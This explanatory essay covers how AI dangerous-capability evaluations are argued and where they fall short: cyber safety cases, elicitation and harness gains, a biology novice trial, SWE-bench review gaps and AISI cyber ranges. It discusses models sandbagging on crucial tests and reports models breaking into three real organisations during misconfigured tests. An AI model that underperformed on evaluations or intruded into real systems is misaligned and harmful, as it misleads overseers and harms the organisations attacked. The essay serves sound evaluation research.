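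The test score doesn't establish any of these premises, so each needs its own evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes what that evidence could be for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper provides only a template, with no results from a real model.

Goemans and colleagues start with a specific threat, in which someone with no technical training uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. They choose one of the least demanding scenarios that could cause serious harm, because a model that can't help with it is unlikely to help with anything harder. The proxy tasks are two sets of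 capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

To support the first premise, the developer could ask experts whether the challenges resemble the necessary steps of a real attack. To know what a score means, it would ideally also have non-experts and apprentices try the challenges with only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% and apprentices 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 15%, the model hasn't raised them to apprentice level. Trials with people are expensive, but RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one with 157 participants, which AISI commissioned to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Goemans and colleagues caution that volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and that a developer may be tempted to choose tasks its model does badly on.

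The evidence needed for the second premise depends on the adversary. A modest effort may be enough to match an unskilled attacker. To match a skilled one, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, harness and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Outside reviewers can then check the records and transcripts. Two gaps remain. People who find a better method may keep it secret, and a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on.

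For the third premise, Redwood Research distinguishes between habits that affect many tasks and habits that affect only a few. A general reluctance to do harm will probably appear while the developer is training a helpful-only model, so the training can remove it, but sandbagging on a handful of crucial tests may never appear during that training. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is a stronger check, particularly if the same procedure has worked on password-locked models. Testers can also check whether the score fits the trend across smaller models in the same family, though many skills don't improve smoothly enough for this to reveal much.

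The safety margin in the fourth premise has to cover whatever the other evidence misses. Goemans and colleagues propose cautious thresholds to address both secret methods and private training data, but they don't say how cautious the thresholds need to be.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities might be better. Small doubts about the premises add up quickly. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the four premises and they are independent, it should be only 66% confident that all four hold (0.9^4). If they aren't independent, the figure could be between 60% and 90%. The probability that the model lacks the skill could be higher, because a model may lack it even when the argument is flawed. The template also rests on assumptions, including that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test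 would underestimate a model.

### Why these conclusions expire

A claim that a model can't do something can become false without any change to the model's weights, because people keep finding better ways to use finished models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating extra training data.

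Because these methods help with different tasks, Davidson and colleagues converted the gains to a common scale. Let *P*(*C*) be the performance of an ordinary model trained with an amount of computation *C*. If an improvement raises that model's performance to *P*′, its compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

*P*(*gC*) = *P*′.

A gain of 5 means the developer would otherwise have needed five times as much training computation to get the same result. Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

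Suppose a developer believes that its model would become dangerous only with ten times as much training computation. One method with a gain of 5 reduces that margin to a factor of 2. A second such method would eliminate it if the gains multiplied, but the two methods may fix the same weakness. The review covers benchmark results up to 2023. The gains may be smaller for current models, since Epoch AI found that harnesses matter most for weaker models.

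Barnett and Thiergart give an example from security testing. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, faults in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts. A safety margin based on the original 5% would have had to be very large to cover the increase.

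Giving a model more computation has a similar effect. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation per attempt. It found no plateau, so a model's failure with one amount of computation doesn't show that it would fail with ten times as much.

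A developer may also replace a model with a new version and keep the name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that observers judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Some of their evidence came from an earlier version that did roughly match GPT-5.5. Scores on several benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they could hardly have shown the later version's lead.

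Retesting is the obvious remedy and works best when the weights stay on the developer's own servers. Redwood Research suggests treating each period between tests as a fixed situation and repeating the tests as methods improve. Goemans and colleagues add monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that a company would have strong commercial reasons not to use the plan. A developer that has published its weights can't withdraw them, so its original argument has to cover improvements for as long as people might use the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until it goes out of service.

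### Written biology tests and laboratory work

By 2025, leading language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedures. This raised the concern that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that scored well on such tests also helped beginners in a real laboratory.

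In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so these filters can't explain any lack of help from the models.

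The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

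Results from the separate tasks are more informative. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, participants with models were also more likely to reach the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. AI access therefore probably helped a little, and it is unlikely to have multiplied the average success rate by more than 2.6.

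The written tests may have overstated the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But some of the trouble came from the models, which often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

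Poor elicitation may also have contributed to the result. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial is also only a proxy for a real attempt. It was easier in that participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a complete project, but it may have been harder in that they had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence about what beginners got from mid-2025 chatbots, and much weaker evidence about practised users, newer models or systems with specialised biology tools.

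### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a more direct comparison, because the people who would use the model's work can judge it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project's official code) without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

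Reviewers differ in what they accept, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

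The size of the gap depends partly on the 68% figure. That figure comes from only 47 human repairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR also assumed that reviewers would reject any repair that failed the tests, although OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. METR checked 27 of the faults and found this problem in one. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but correcting for the observed rate made little difference.

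Reviewers rejected some repairs for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Other repairs broke something else in the program or didn't fix the original fault. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have dealt with many of the complaints. The study shows that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, at least for these five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

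Work that a maintainer would reject can still save time. In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its repairs and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original programmers had spent 1.3 hours on average on the tasks. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the code. If they are about right, a company that wants finished code would get less than the test score suggests, but a programmer who wants a first draft might still benefit.

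### Simulated networks and real ones

AISI's cyber ranges imitate real attacks more closely than capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time. In a range called The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

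AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement over the earlier version could easily be luck, since two models with the same success rate would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI was right not to treat that failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

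The ranges are easier for the model than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, which contains weaknesses that experts have arranged into a route to the goal. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks common defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI reported in July 2026 that its ranges still lacked these defences. Its later Zero Energy range, however, had no deliberately built way in.

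The absence of defenders can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ends the attack. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is 0.95^32, or 19%, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, the success rate would fall only to 43%. A model that knew about the defenders might take quieter steps. Converting a result on an undefended range into a success rate on a defended one therefore requires measuring how often the model gets caught.

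AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and that the tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Given the first conclusion, a developer of such a model can't argue that it is safe because it is unable to attack weakly defended networks. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop people from using this ability.

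The same ranges can also understate what a model can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still getting further with larger budgets up to that limit. The token limit doesn't offset the lack of defenders, because extra tokens may not help an attacker who has already been caught.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models on a defended network. It gave them no supporting software, or harness, and scored each one from the network's logs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. This is some evidence that defences don't stop the strongest model. But as the article's headline suggests, the other models' failures are a poor guide to what they could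 do with a harness.

At least part of the skill carries over to real systems. AISI had staff use several leading models to look for faults in a copy of its research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. In two weeks, the staff found several faults, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff directed the search, this shows that the models can help people find real faults, but not that a model could have broken in from outside by itself.

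Some tests have reached real targets by mistake. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Unlike AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, this one reached real computers, so the evidence doesn't depend on a simulation being realistic.

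The break-ins prove that the models could get into those three organisations under the conditions of the tests. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of organisations the models tried and failed to enter. An attacker that can choose among many targets will tend to get into the weakest ones, so three successes reveal little about how the models would perform against a network with good security and staff who watch for intruders. To learn more about defended targets from such incidents, investigators would need to record which defences the models met, which attempts those defences blocked, and how long it took anyone to notice.
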